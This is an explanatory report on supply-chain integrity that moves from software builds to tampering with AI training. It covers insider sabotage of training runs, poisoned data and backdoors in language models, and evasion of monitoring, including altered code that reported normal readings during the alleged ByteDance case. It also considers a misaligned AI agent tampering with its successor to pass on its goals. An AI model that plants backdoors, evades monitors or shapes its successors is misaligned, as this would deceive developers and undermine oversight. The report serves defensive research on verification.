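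When thousands of packages fail the check for harmless reasons, one more failure attracts no attention. If a package has matched for years and suddenly stops, someone has a good reason to investigate, and the new rule, unlike voluntary rebuilding, keeps that package out of testing in the meantime. The rule would stop a tampered build like the SolarWinds one even if nobody suspected anything.

The critics' better argument is that contributors could have spent some of their twelve years of reproducibility work reading source code, which is where the XZ attacker hid the payload. But once rebuilding works, it runs automatically on every new version, while people have to review each change afresh.

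The new gate is also vulnerable because it depends on one service's results. Someone who controlled both a build machine and reproduce.debian.net could let a tampered package through. Levsen, who helps run the service, asks in his slides whether users really want to put all their trust in him. By May 2026 five or six groups were running rebuilders for Debian, and he wanted more, along with a public log for comparing their results.

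### Provenance and rebuilding on the same attacks

A provenance record is a statement by the service that did the build, while a rebuild is a second build done by someone else. The table compares how much each would have helped in the attacks so far, assuming that the builds were reproducible and that the rebuilder used the official public source or, for SolarWinds, the company's own repository.

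| Attack | Signed record or signature from the pipeline | Independent rebuild |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | A record from the compromised server would have looked normal | Mismatch |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | A record would have correctly listed the tampered tarball | Match from the tarball; mismatch from the repository if the backdoor activated |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | No record from the official pipeline | Mismatch |
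| TanStack, May 2026 | Valid, with the correct repository, script and branch | Mismatch |
| Red Hat, June 2026 | Valid, but with a temporary branch | Mismatch with the main branch |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Valid signature from the official pipeline | Mismatch |

Rebuilding does better in the table partly because of the assumptions. Many npm and PyPI packages are not reproducible, and a mismatch is evidence of tampering only if an untampered build would have matched. SLSA's maintainers recommend independent rebuilders for attacks like TanStack's, because a separate machine would not have loaded the altered cache. They also note that users can install the rebuilder's copy, which protects them even when the two copies are too different to compare.

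Records have advantages that the table leaves out. They are available immediately, work for closed-source software, and help investigators reconstruct what happened. For example, a record let BoostSecurity link a malicious Red Hat package to a branch that had existed for about a second. A rebuild would have shown that the package was wrong but not which job or account had produced it.

Rebuilding prevents harm only if the distributor holds a release back until the result arrives. A rebuild may take hours, while the TanStack attacker published 84 malicious versions in six minutes, and users could install them immediately. Debian can hold releases back because packages normally wait before entering its testing distribution, but npm and PyPI publish immediately by default.

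The two methods also depend on each other. Debian's rebuilders could not recreate the original build environment without the list that the official build machine wrote. If rebuilders also use that list, or any provenance record, to choose the source code, an attacker can direct them to the wrong source. Someone who followed the Red Hat record to its temporary branch and repeated the build would probably have reproduced the malicious package exactly.

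## Tampering with AI training by people who are trusted with it

In the SolarWinds attack, malware swapped a file during the build, so the build server compiled code that no reviewer had seen. The machines that built XZ Utils for Debian and Fedora worked correctly, but a trusted maintainer had already tampered with the source. Someone who works on an AI model could try either approach. Former colleagues of an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, allege that in 2024 he did something close to the SolarWinds attack.

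### Two kinds of tampering with a training run

In a SolarWinds-type case, the approved data and code stay clean in the repository, but someone changes the copies that the cluster loads. Suppose an administrator alters the cluster's copy of a training file, lets the cluster train on it for a while and then restores the original. Anyone who inspects the files later will find nothing wrong, but the training has already changed the weights, which the developer then signs and releases as usual.

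The attacker would have more time than at SolarWinds, because a large training run lasts for weeks. Checking the files' hashes at the start would not reveal a later change. But engineers watch a long run closely, and a crude change might show up as a jump in the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts.

In an XZ-type case, the harmful material goes through review in the open. An engineer with a good record submits new fine-tuning examples, saying they fix a known weakness. Colleagues read a few dozen, see the test scores improve and approve the set. Some of the examples they did not read teach the model something harmful. Jia Tan hid the XZ payload in test files that nobody expected to be readable, and a large dataset can hide harmful examples in a similar way.

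*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with open-source software and includes a malicious insider at an honest organisation among its attackers. The insider has to get past the organisation's code review, data audits, access limits and pre-release tests. One example is an engineer who adds poisoned data so that the model writes less secure code.

Repeating the training could expose a swapped file, if the developer could afford a second run and get comparable results. It would not help in a case like XZ, because the second model would learn the same hidden behaviour from the same approved data.

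### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance dismissed the intern, Tian Keyu, in August 2024. An internal memo accused him of tampering with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources (Wang and Jin, *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*). Rumours put the losses at tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called this seriously exaggerated and said its commercial projects and large models were unaffected (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*).

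Tian admits interfering with a colleague's work but denies poisoning anything. He told a podcast in October 2026 that another intern had been taking other people's computing resources and stopping their programs, and that complaining to the team's leader had achieved nothing. On the day the podcast appeared, several former colleagues published a much more serious account under their own names. The table compares the three versions.

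| | ByteDance | Tian | Former colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Period | June and July 2024 | About ten days | March to 30 July 2024 |
| Actions | Tampered with code to disrupt training | Stopped or stalled another intern's jobs about five times | Altered training code, installed libraries and stored data |
| Work affected | One research project | That intern's experiments | Two projects, LlamaGen (images) and Goku (video) |

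Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) details the colleagues' allegations and cautions that they are one side's account. The first concerns LlamaGen, a small project whose training failed for weeks. The colleagues say Tian had corrupted text-related data on shared storage in a way that automatic checks did not detect. The lead researcher suspected a storage fault. Training recovered only after he downloaded the original files again from their public source and locked them. Comparing the two copies would have revealed the tampering, but he had no reason to do so.

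The problems then appeared in Goku, which ran on hundreds of processors. From May to July, engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked in shifts around the clock to find out why training kept failing. About one machine in a hundred would malfunction, then work normally when they tested it alone. The XZ backdoor was similarly inactive outside certain kinds of package build.

Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) explains that one alleged change made the order of the training data depend on the current time. This made every run different, so engineers could not replay a fault to trace its cause. Other files allegedly sent normal readings to the monitoring system while training went wrong, or restored the original dates on altered files.

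On 30 July, the team found altered code in one machine's copy of PyTorch, the training framework. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owners had used that machine. The next day, the team found files in his personal directory that seemed to explain the earlier faults. His colleagues also say he attended the debugging meetings, where he could hear what they planned to check next.

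ifeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) checked the backgrounds of three named witnesses and found that two were joint first authors on the Goku project. This supports the document's authenticity, but it does not settle the technical claims. Tian had not publicly answered them by 15 October.

ByteDance sued for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). Mo and Goh (2024) described the alleged target as large language model training, although both projects in the colleagues' account generated images or video. The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages, according to ifeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), which cites a ruling reviewed by Bloomberg. The court rejected ByteDance's larger claim and its demand for a public apology. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026.

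A Beijing court sentenced an algorithm engineer to five years and ten months in prison in what Sina's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) calls the city's first criminal case over damage to an AI model.

If the colleagues are right, the Goku tampering closely resembles the SolarWinds attack, because the official version of PyTorch was clean but the copy that ran on the machine had been altered. The purpose was different, though. The SolarWinds intruders took care not to break the build, whereas the alleged sabotage made training fail. Even with an obvious fault to investigate, dozens of people took months to suspect a person. Someone planting a backdoor would want training to go well, so there might be no fault to investigate.

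### xAI and Grok's prompt

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the instructions that a chatbot receives along with each user's message. According to a company statement quoted by VentureBeat, someone made the change at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May.

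This incident affected only deployment. xAI did not report any change to Grok's training or weights, and it could undo the damage by restoring the old prompt. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI admitted that someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes. It also promised further checks on employees. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February.

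This account comes entirely from xAI, which had an interest in blaming an individual. If it is accurate, one person changed how a widely used chatbot answered political questions without getting a colleague's approval. Few kinds of tampering would be easier to detect, since the prompt is readable and Grok's answers were obviously odd.

xAI responded by publishing Grok's prompts so that anyone could review them. Readers still have to trust that the servers use the published version.

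### The "AI Integrity" threat model

In *AI Integrity*, a policy report for the US government, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) try to cover the whole range of such attacks. They define integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised changes that could compromise a model's behaviour. They separate sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They divide subversion into bias, backdoors and secret loyalties.

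| Attack | Effect on the model | Banerjee and Aarne's view of detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sabotage | Less capable, less reliable or slower | Fairly easy, using performance tests |
| Ideological bias | Slanted answers across a whole subject | Easy, by asking many questions on the subject |
| Basic backdoor | Harmful behaviour when a trigger appears | Hard, because tests may never include the trigger |
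| Secret loyalty | Works for the attacker in many situations, without a trigger | Hardest, because the model may deceive its testers |

When they wrote their report, Banerjee and Aarne thought that models could not yet act on a secret loyalty but might soon be able to.

Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned data the main way to tamper with a model's training. Outsiders can publish harmful text on the web and hope that a developer collects it for pretraining, but they cannot tell whether it will get through the filters or have the intended effect. Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used in training its R1 model. Users could then exploit that text to get around R1's safeguards.

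Post-training data mostly comes from private sources, so tampering with it usually requires an insider, who can study the filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies also check this data less carefully because they expect attacks to come from the web.

Banerjee and Aarne are less worried about direct changes to the weights, which they expect to cause a visible jump in the loss. But their examples are crude, such as adding random noise. Zingg and colleagues describe more precise editing methods that can insert a chosen behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne do worry about an attacker who trains a poisoned model separately and swaps it for the real one, and they recommend signing checkpoints and comparing hashes.

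The report excludes attacks on the training infrastructure itself, although it describes them as quite plausible. Most of what the ByteDance intern's colleagues allege is therefore outside its scope. The exclusion also means that the report's confidence about detecting sabotage needs qualifying, because the ByteDance team could see that training was failing but not that anyone was causing it.

Banerjee and Aarne rank foreign governments as the most likely attackers and consider insiders moderately likely. The two can overlap, since an intelligence service may recruit an employee. Banerjee and Aarne consider terrorist groups about as likely as insiders but expect them to be less successful, and they think ordinary criminals have easier ways to make money. Misaligned AI agents, whose goals conflict with their developers' intentions, are another possible attacker. These rankings are judgements,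 because there are too few known cases to base them on counts.

Executives get special attention because a chief executive may be able to override security controls, justify unusual access and influence the people who investigate. Junior engineers have less authority, but they work directly with the data and weights and attract less notice.

### How few documents a backdoor needs

The size of the training data could help protect a model from outside attackers if poisoned text had to make up a fixed share of that data to create a backdoor. Poisoning a larger model would then take far more text.

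In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in models of different sizes. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and gave the larger models proportionally more data. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

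The backdoor was simple and made the model produce gibberish when its input contained a trigger phrase. The result does not show that 250 documents could train a model to write subtly insecure code, or that the same number would be enough to backdoor the far larger models in use today. Banerjee and Aarne also cite tests on 24 other models, in which the larger ones learned harmful behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than the smaller ones.

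To show what the number could mean for filtering, Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens. Their calculation runs as follows:

1. The 250 documents average 1,150 tokens each, or about 287,000 tokens in total.
2. A filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text lets one token in a thousand through.
3. To get 287,000 tokens past the filter, the attacker must publish about 287 million.
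4. That is only 0.00029% of the training data.

The calculation assumes that 250 documents would be enough to poison a model almost 400 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues tested. It also assumes that the filter misses documents at random, although a skilled attacker would write text that the filter tends to miss.

In this example, an outsider needs roughly 250,000 documents, while an insider who can add documents after the filter has run needs only 250, about as many as one person could write.

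### When the data looks honest

Reviewers cannot always catch poisoned examples by reading them. Banerjee and Aarne describe *Phantom Transfer*, in which Draganov and colleagues poisoned post-training data so subtly that a language model could not filter it out, even after they told the model exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour to expect.

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues showed that a model can learn both a backdoor's trigger and its harmful response by generalising from training examples that contain neither. A reviewer could therefore read every example, correctly judge each one harmless and still approve a dataset that plants a backdoor.

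Cloud and colleagues found a related effect, which they call subliminal learning. When a model with a particular trait writes text unrelated to that trait, a second model trained on the text picks up the trait. The effect depends on both models starting from the same base model. It matters because developers increasingly train models on text their own models have written.

These methods pose a harder problem than XZ Utils, where analysts could unscramble the malicious code once they knew where to look. The harm may lie in the combined effect of thousands of training examples, with no single file to find. A training run that followed the approved instructions exactly would still produce a compromised model.

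### Tampering with only the random numbers

In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that clean data and code may not be enough either. They studied a client who pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. A bank might use one to approve or refuse loans.

The first method uses digital signatures, which developers also use to sign code. The trainer adds a hidden check to the model. If small details of a loan application form a valid signature made with the trainer's secret key, the model reverses its decision, and otherwise it behaves normally. Nobody without the key can forge a signature, so no practical amount of testing will find an application that the model treats differently than a model without the backdoor would. This works for any classifier, provided that secure digital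 signatures exist, an assumption that most of modern computer security relies on. But someone who examines the model's weights, rather than only testing its answers, may notice the added check.

The second method hides the backdoor from them as well. It applies to random Fourier features, a simple kind of model. To build one, the trainer draws a large set of random numbers, which stay fixed, and trains a final layer on top. A dishonest trainer draws numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern, then uses the client's data and follows the agreed training method exactly. Anyone who knows the pattern can change the model's decision by slightly altering the input.

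Even with all the weights and training data, an investigator cannot efficiently distinguish a model backdoored through its random numbers from one trained honestly. Rerunning the training with the recorded random numbers would produce exactly the same model, backdoor included, so a perfect match would not rule out tampering with those numbers.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

- A mathematical problem called continuous learning with errors is too hard for any practical computer. It is related to problems that newer encryption methods rely on, and cryptographers generally believe this but have not proved it.
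- The trainer chooses the random numbers, and the client accepts them. If the numbers came from a source that the trainer could not influence, this attack would fail.
- The model is of the simple kind described. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar construction for a small neural network with random weights, using a different assumption, but their proofs about visible weights do not cover large language models.

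Training a language model also involves random numbers, which usually set the starting weights and the order of the data. Zingg and colleagues note that an attacker can poison a model just by controlling which data it sees or in what order. The attacker doesn't have to alter any documents. Publishing the code that loads the data can help reviewers catch this kind of attack.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

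Much of a training pipeline is ordinary software, so the lessons from software apply to it. A developer can compare the PyTorch files on each machine with the official release, which would have exposed the altered library in the ByteDance case. A hash protects finished weights just as it protects any other file.

The comparison is much weaker when it comes to inspecting the weights. FireEye's analysts could read the decompiled SolarWinds update, but nobody can yet read a model's weights in the same way. Zingg and colleagues stress that there is no clear link between particular weights and what a model does. Researchers have built detectors that find some backdoors, but the detectors often fail when the harmful behaviour has no trigger.

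People write source code to make a program's behaviour clear, and a skilled reviewer can usually work out what a line does. Training data is also readable, but reading a document does not show what a model will learn from it when it is combined with billions of others.

Zingg and colleagues conclude that, because training is so hard to repeat, users of even a fully open model have to trust its developer in a way that users of a reproducible program do not.

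A compromised model is also harder to repair than compromised software. Lasse Collin published a clean version of XZ Utils two months after Andres Freund announced the backdoor. A model's developer can try to train harmful behaviour away, but Zingg and colleagues warn that this is unreliable and sometimes only teaches the model to hide it. The sure remedy is to find the bad data and retrain from scratch without it.

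Investigators may also struggle to establish who was responsible. The changes in the XZ repository carried Jia Tan's name, but an insider who poisons a dataset can claim that the text was already on the web when the company collected it.

Malicious code does what its author wrote, but the effect of poisoned training data is hard to predict, which puts the attacker at a disadvantage. An outsider may have only one attempt and may never learn whether it worked. An insider could reduce this uncertainty by testing the data on a small model first, if the company lets staff run experiments without explaining each one.

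### When AI agents write the code

AI agents now write much of the code at leading laboratories. As an early example, Banerjee and Aarne cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, who reported that AI had written all the code he contributed in December 2025. An agent that works on training code has some of an insider's access, and it may be following instructions from an employee or an intruder, or acting without instructions.

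Anthropic acknowledges that, in the worst case, its models might insert bugs or design flawed experiments that make the next generation less safe. Banerjee and Aarne likewise warn that a misaligned model could tamper with its successor to pass on its own goals.

Ken Thompson's compiler passed its backdoor on to later versions of itself, but it could only recognise particular source code and add fixed text to it. A capable AI agent could adapt its changes to new code and give a plausible reason for each one. It could also influence its successor through the training data it writes, although subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from seemingly unrelated data, would not work if the successor had a different base model.

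Agents also make code review harder, because they can produce more changes than people can read carefully. A company may respond by having a second agent review the first one's work, but if both are copies of the same model, they may share a backdoor or blind spot. A model from another developer would be a more independent reviewer, much as a second compiler is in David Wheeler's test.

The threat of dismissal or prosecution does not apply to an agent. To hide their own role, an employee could instruct an agent to make a harmful change, so that the repository lists the agent as the author. The company would then need a record of who gave the instruction. An agent is easier to monitor than a person in one respect, since the company can log every instruction it receives and every command it runs. Those logs help only if neither the agent nor the employee directing it can edit them, and if someone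 has time to read them.

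## 2021 to 2025: attempts to verify a training run without repeating it

A second training run could expose a file swapped during the first, as a second build would have done at SolarWinds. But it could cost as much as the first run and would probably produce different weights even without tampering. From 2021, researchers looked for cheaper checks that could distinguish tampering from this ordinary variation.

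### Why two honest runs give different weights

Computers store a model's weights as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. Rounding happens after every addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

- Starting with the large number, 100 + 0.4 = 100.4, which rounds to 100. Adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again.
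- Starting with the small numbers, 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Then 100 + 0.8 = 100.8, which rounds to 101.

Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is not associative, so grouping the numbers differently can change the sum. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example in the 32-bit format, which keeps about seven digits. Adding 10.02, 13.1628132 and 0.2 in that order gives 23.3828144, but adding the 0.2 before the 13.1628132 gives 23.3828125. These sums differ by about two millionths. Rounding them to the coarser 16-bit format gives 23.390625 and 23.375, a difference about 8,000 times larger.

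Training involves vast numbers of such sums. A GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI training, splits each sum among thousands of parallel threads. Different models of GPU divide the work differently, and delays in fetching data from memory can also change the order of the additions.

Random draws are another source of differences. Training usually starts from random weights, and many developers switch off random parts of the network at each step. Fixing the seed, the number from which a random-number generator starts, is not enough. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), a report on a model whose training outsiders can replay, points out that the same seed gives different random numbers on an ordinary processor, on Nvidia's chips and on Apple's. The order of the training data can vary too. With conventional software, changing the number of machines changes which examples the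 model sees together in one step.

Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism from reproducibility. A deterministic computation gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software, and most training frameworks have a mode for this. A reproducible computation also gives exactly the same bits on different hardware. An outside auditor usually needs reproducibility because they rarely have the same chips as the developer. In tests by Srivastava and colleagues, training runs with the same data order and seed produced identical models when repeated on one type of GPU, but different models on other types.

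Each training step starts from the weights that the last one produced, so small discrepancies grow. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues measured this growth by repeating the whole training of a small image classifier with the same starting weights and data order. The two final models were about 96% as far apart as two models trained independently. Repeating a single step from a saved checkpoint gave a difference of 0.1% on the same scale. A deterministic mode reduced the difference after full training to about 57%, but it slowed training, made the model less accurate, and did not help with a larger classifier.

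Comparing the final weights of two runs is therefore almost useless as a test for tampering. A more promising test compares short stretches of training, with both parties starting each stretch from the same checkpoint.

### Proof-of-learning

Jia and colleagues wanted developers to be able to prove that they had trained a model, in case someone stole it and claimed it as their own. They also wanted a company that hires outside machines for training to be able to check the work. Their method, proof-of-learning, has four steps:

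1. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and records the settings, which examples went into each step, and a signature of those examples.
2. The verifier checks that the starting weights look random. If the developer started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof.
3. In each pass through the data, the verifier picks the few intervals in which the weights changed most. It loads the checkpoint at the start of each one and replays the training up to the next checkpoint.
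4. The verifier accepts the proof if every replay ends close enough to the developer's checkpoint.

In the notation of *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), every recorded step has to satisfy this condition:

```
d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε
```

Here θᵢ is one recorded set of weights, xᵢ is the data the developer used next, and g is the training procedure. The verifier applies g, measures the distance d between the result and the next recorded weights, and accepts any distance up to the tolerance ε.

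Checking only the largest changes saves effort. Jia and colleagues also expected these changes to be the most revealing, since honest training moves the weights in small steps and a forger would probably have to make a large jump somewhere. They tested the method on two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, each trained for about 78,000 steps on 50,000 small images. Saving one checkpoint per pass through the data, as many developers already do, kept the replay errors well below the distance between unrelated models. They argued that forging a proof would take at least as much work as training the model honestly, but did not prove this in general.

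### Forged proofs and the room inside a tolerance

Within months, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) published a counterexample in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*. They started with a finished model they had not trained, invented a series of earlier checkpoints, and adjusted the training examples until the replayed steps fell within the tolerance. This took less computation than honest training.

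Fang, Jia and colleagues, who included several of the method's inventors, tested Zhang's attack in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). They could not get one version to work, and found that another succeeded only if the forger chose the spacing of the checkpoints, which the verifier should choose. Their own forgeries needed far less computation and did not depend on the spacing. In one, every claimed change was so small that no replay could differ from the claimed result by more than the tolerance. Another made only the largest changes genuine and invented the rest, because the verifier checked only the largest.

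The forgers were claiming credit for training they had not done. An insider who tampers with a real run only has to get the altered part past verification, because almost all of the record is genuine. Fang and colleagues point out that a loose tolerance could let someone steer training towards different final weights.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that honest replays of an interval differ by up to 1 unit because of the hardware, so the verifier allows 2 to be safe. Tampering that moves the weights by 1 unit will always pass. The verifier then starts the next interval from the developer's own checkpoint, which already includes the shift, so the tamperer can repeat it. Over 200 intervals the weights could move by as much as 200 units, if the shifts all point the same way and later training does not undo them. Fang and colleagues did not try to plant a backdoor this way, so their results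 do not show how much harm an attacker could do within a realistic tolerance.

Reducing the tolerance too far makes the verifier reject honest runs. The lowest workable tolerance changes during training and depends on the hardware and software, so no fixed value is right throughout. Fang and colleagues suggested a tolerance that shrinks when the claimed change is small. This stopped every attack known at the time, but they could not prove that it would stop new ones.

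### Proof-of-training-data

A proof-of-learning verifier mainly wants to know whether the training took place. A regulator might care more about what the model learned from. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a set of tests for this, to which they gave the name proof-of-training-data. The developer gives a trusted verifier the data, code and checkpoints, and the tests work as follows:

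1. Before training, the developer computes a hash from the whole dataset and uses it to set the random seed. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one example would change the entire order, so the developer cannot easily invent a different dataset afterwards that fits the same checkpoints.
2. The verifier takes a sample of the text that the developer claims to have used between two checkpoints and measures how well each checkpoint predicts it, compared with text kept out of training. Models predict text best just after training on it, so the score should peak at the second of the two checkpoints.
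3. The verifier looks for intervals in which the weights moved unusually far, and replays those.

The second test relies on a short-lived form of memorisation that Choi and colleagues believed nobody had documented before. They found it in a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that they retrained themselves, and in published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to a billion weights. The first two tests added only about 1.3% to the computation needed for training when the verifier sampled 1% of the text. They detected invented checkpoints and records spliced together from two runs, and could also detect that a developer had skipped some of the declared data.

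Undeclared data is much harder to find, because a verifier cannot test whether a model remembers text that the verifier has never seen. Choi and colleagues secretly added data to one of the 18 intervals in their GPT-2 run, either 50% more ordinary web text or 5% more computer code. The memorisation test did not detect the addition, but the weights moved noticeably further than usual in that interval, and replaying it confirmed the tampering. A developer could hide the extra movement by leaving out some of the declared text, but the memorisation test might then reveal the omission.

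A backdoor may need far less data than the 5% addition, which came to roughly 25 million tokens in an interval of about 490 million. The 250 poisoned documents that were enough in Souly's experiments contain fewer tokens than the roughly 490,000 that the GPT-2 run processed in each of its 18,000 steps. An addition that small might not produce a visible jump in the weights. Without a jump to look for, a verifier who replayed one interval at random would have a 1 in 18 chance of picking the right one, and even then the effect might be smaller than the tolerance for hardware differences.

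Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors, and *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) likewise criticises memorisation tests for rarely detecting undeclared additions. Choi and colleagues' method also does not cover reinforcement learning, because the model produces its own data during training and the developer cannot fix the order in advance. Developers now use reinforcement learning for a large part of shaping a model's behaviour.

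### Matching a run exactly on different hardware

If two honest runs gave identical weights, the verifier would not need a tolerance. Changing a single training example would almost certainly change the weights, and therefore their hash, however little it affected the model's behaviour. Srivastava and colleagues achieved this across different GPUs by controlling how the developer and the auditor round their numbers:

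1. The developer computes in a 64-bit format and rounds the output of each layer of the network to 32 bits. Discrepancies between GPUs begin in the last digits, so the rounding removes nearly all of them.
2. Occasionally a value falls so close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers that one GPU would round it up and another would round it down. The developer logs which way it rounded in these cases.
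3. The auditor repeats the training on its own hardware and follows the log whenever its own rounding would have gone the other way.
4. Both parties hash their checkpoints and arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree, in which each hash summarises the two below it. If the single hash at the top matches, every checkpoint matches. If not, they work down the tree to the first checkpoint that differs.

A judge can then settle the dispute by repeating only the training between the last matching checkpoint and the first one that differs. This also protects the developer from an auditor's false accusation.

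Srivastava and colleagues tested the method by training ResNet-50 from scratch and fine-tuning GPT-2 on Shakespeare. It gave identical weights for every pairing of three types of Nvidia GPU. Training took the developer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step, but the developer could not predict which ones and so had to log far more. For GPT-2 the compressed log was about 20 megabytes per step, which would come to two terabytes over 100,000 steps.

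Cryptographers call such schemes optimistic because the client accepts the model unless someone has a reason to challenge it. The auditor has to repeat the whole run after a challenge, so these schemes save computation by auditing rarely. A well-hidden backdoor may never make the client suspicious enough to ask for an audit.

The rounding log also leaves a dishonest developer a little freedom to try several combinations of rounding choices and keep the model it likes best. Srivastava and colleagues think this freedom is far too limited to plant a chosen backdoor, since the developer would still have to use the agreed data and settings, but they recommend studying it further.

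### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could use one to prove that a model came from a particular dataset and training procedure without showing anyone the data, and nobody would have to repeat the run.

The developer first publishes commitments to the data and the starting weights. These commitments keep the data and weights hidden from others and prevent the developer from changing them later. Software then turns every calculation in a training step into equations and produces a proof that the committed numbers satisfy them. It can combine the proofs for many steps into one short proof for the whole run. Producing a false proof would require breaking the underlying cryptography.

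The proof is quick to check but extremely slow to produce. The best-known measurements come from a 2024 system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, who proved single training steps for an image classifier with about 10 million weights. Srivastava and colleagues report that each step took 22 minutes to prove, with only 16 images per step. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) cites the same work but puts the time at about 15 minutes. At those rates, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take about three to four years, for a model thousands of times smaller than today's large language models. Arun and colleagues estimate that producing a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the work being proved.

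Verifiable training has become faster for some narrower tasks. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) report 17 to 31 seconds per step for a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on to the model, and less than a fifth of a second to check the final proof. They replaced some of the usual arithmetic with approximations that are easier to prove, which made the model slightly worse.

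Even a proof that required little compute would not protect against poisoned data that the developer's own staff had approved. The proof would correctly show that the model was trained on the committed dataset, and outsiders could not check that dataset for poison if the developer kept it secret.

Some developers may prefer to rely on hardware. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a prototype that uses a security chip found in most servers to sign a record linking the software and data of a fine-tuning run to the resulting weights. The record is similar to build provenance for software. This method avoids both repeating the run and producing a proof that takes a lot of computation, but it requires everyone to trust the chip. The prototype covered only fine-tuning, had not had an outside security audit and could not detect poisoned data.

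### Verde and the search for the first different step

Gensyn, a company that wants to train models on a network of strangers' computers, developed a method called Verde to check the results. Verde gives the same training job to two or more providers. If they return the same weights, the client accepts them. If not, a referee with little computing power works out who is wrong. The referee will always pick the right result if at least one provider is honest.

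Suppose providers A and B each train a model for 100,000 steps from the same initial weights, and B uses an altered example at step 63,418. Their final weights differ, so at some step their weights must have stopped matching.

The classic way to find that step is binary search. The referee asks both providers for the hash of their weights after step 50,000. The hashes match, so the runs diverged later. The hashes at step 75,000 differ, so the runs diverged before then, and those at step 62,500 match, which places the divergence between 62,500 and 75,000. Each comparison halves the range, so 17 comparisons are always enough for 100,000 steps, because 2¹⁷ is 131,072.

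Arun and colleagues found it more efficient to compare up to about 100 hashes at a time, since hashes are tiny. With 100 per round, the search needs only three rounds:

| Round | Hashes compared | Last match | First difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Every 1,000 steps of the run | Step 63,000 | Step 64,000 |
| 2 | Every 10 steps between those two | Step 63,410 | Step 63,420 |
| 3 | Every step between those two | Step 63,417 | Step 63,418 |

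The providers save the first set of hashes and the matching checkpoints during training. They produce the other sets by replaying 1,000 steps and then 10, about 1% of the run. The referee has not trained anything so far.

A single step of a large model may still be too much computation for the referee to repeat, so the providers break step 63,418 into its individual operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. They hash each operation's inputs and outputs, and the referee looks for the first operation on which they disagree. In this case B's input is different, and the referee can compare it with the data that the client supplied. If only the outputs had differed, the referee would have repeated that one operation, which takes roughly a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

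All of this depends on honest providers getting identical results on different hardware. Arun and colleagues wrote a software library called RepOps that performs additions in the same order on every GPU. They preferred this to Srivastava's rounding logs, partly because nothing guarantees that hardware discrepancies will stay within the extra digits. The fixed order prevents the chip from working in the fastest way, so training a language model with a billion weights took 67% longer on an A100, a powerful data-centre GPU, and 374% longer on a smaller one.

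With Verde, the referee doesn't have to repeat the run, but at least two providers still have to do all of it. Arun and colleagues estimate that the total, including the slower arithmetic, is less than ten times the computation of one ordinary run, far less than a zero-knowledge proof would need. A company whose largest runs already take up most of its computers may not have the capacity for even twice the computation.

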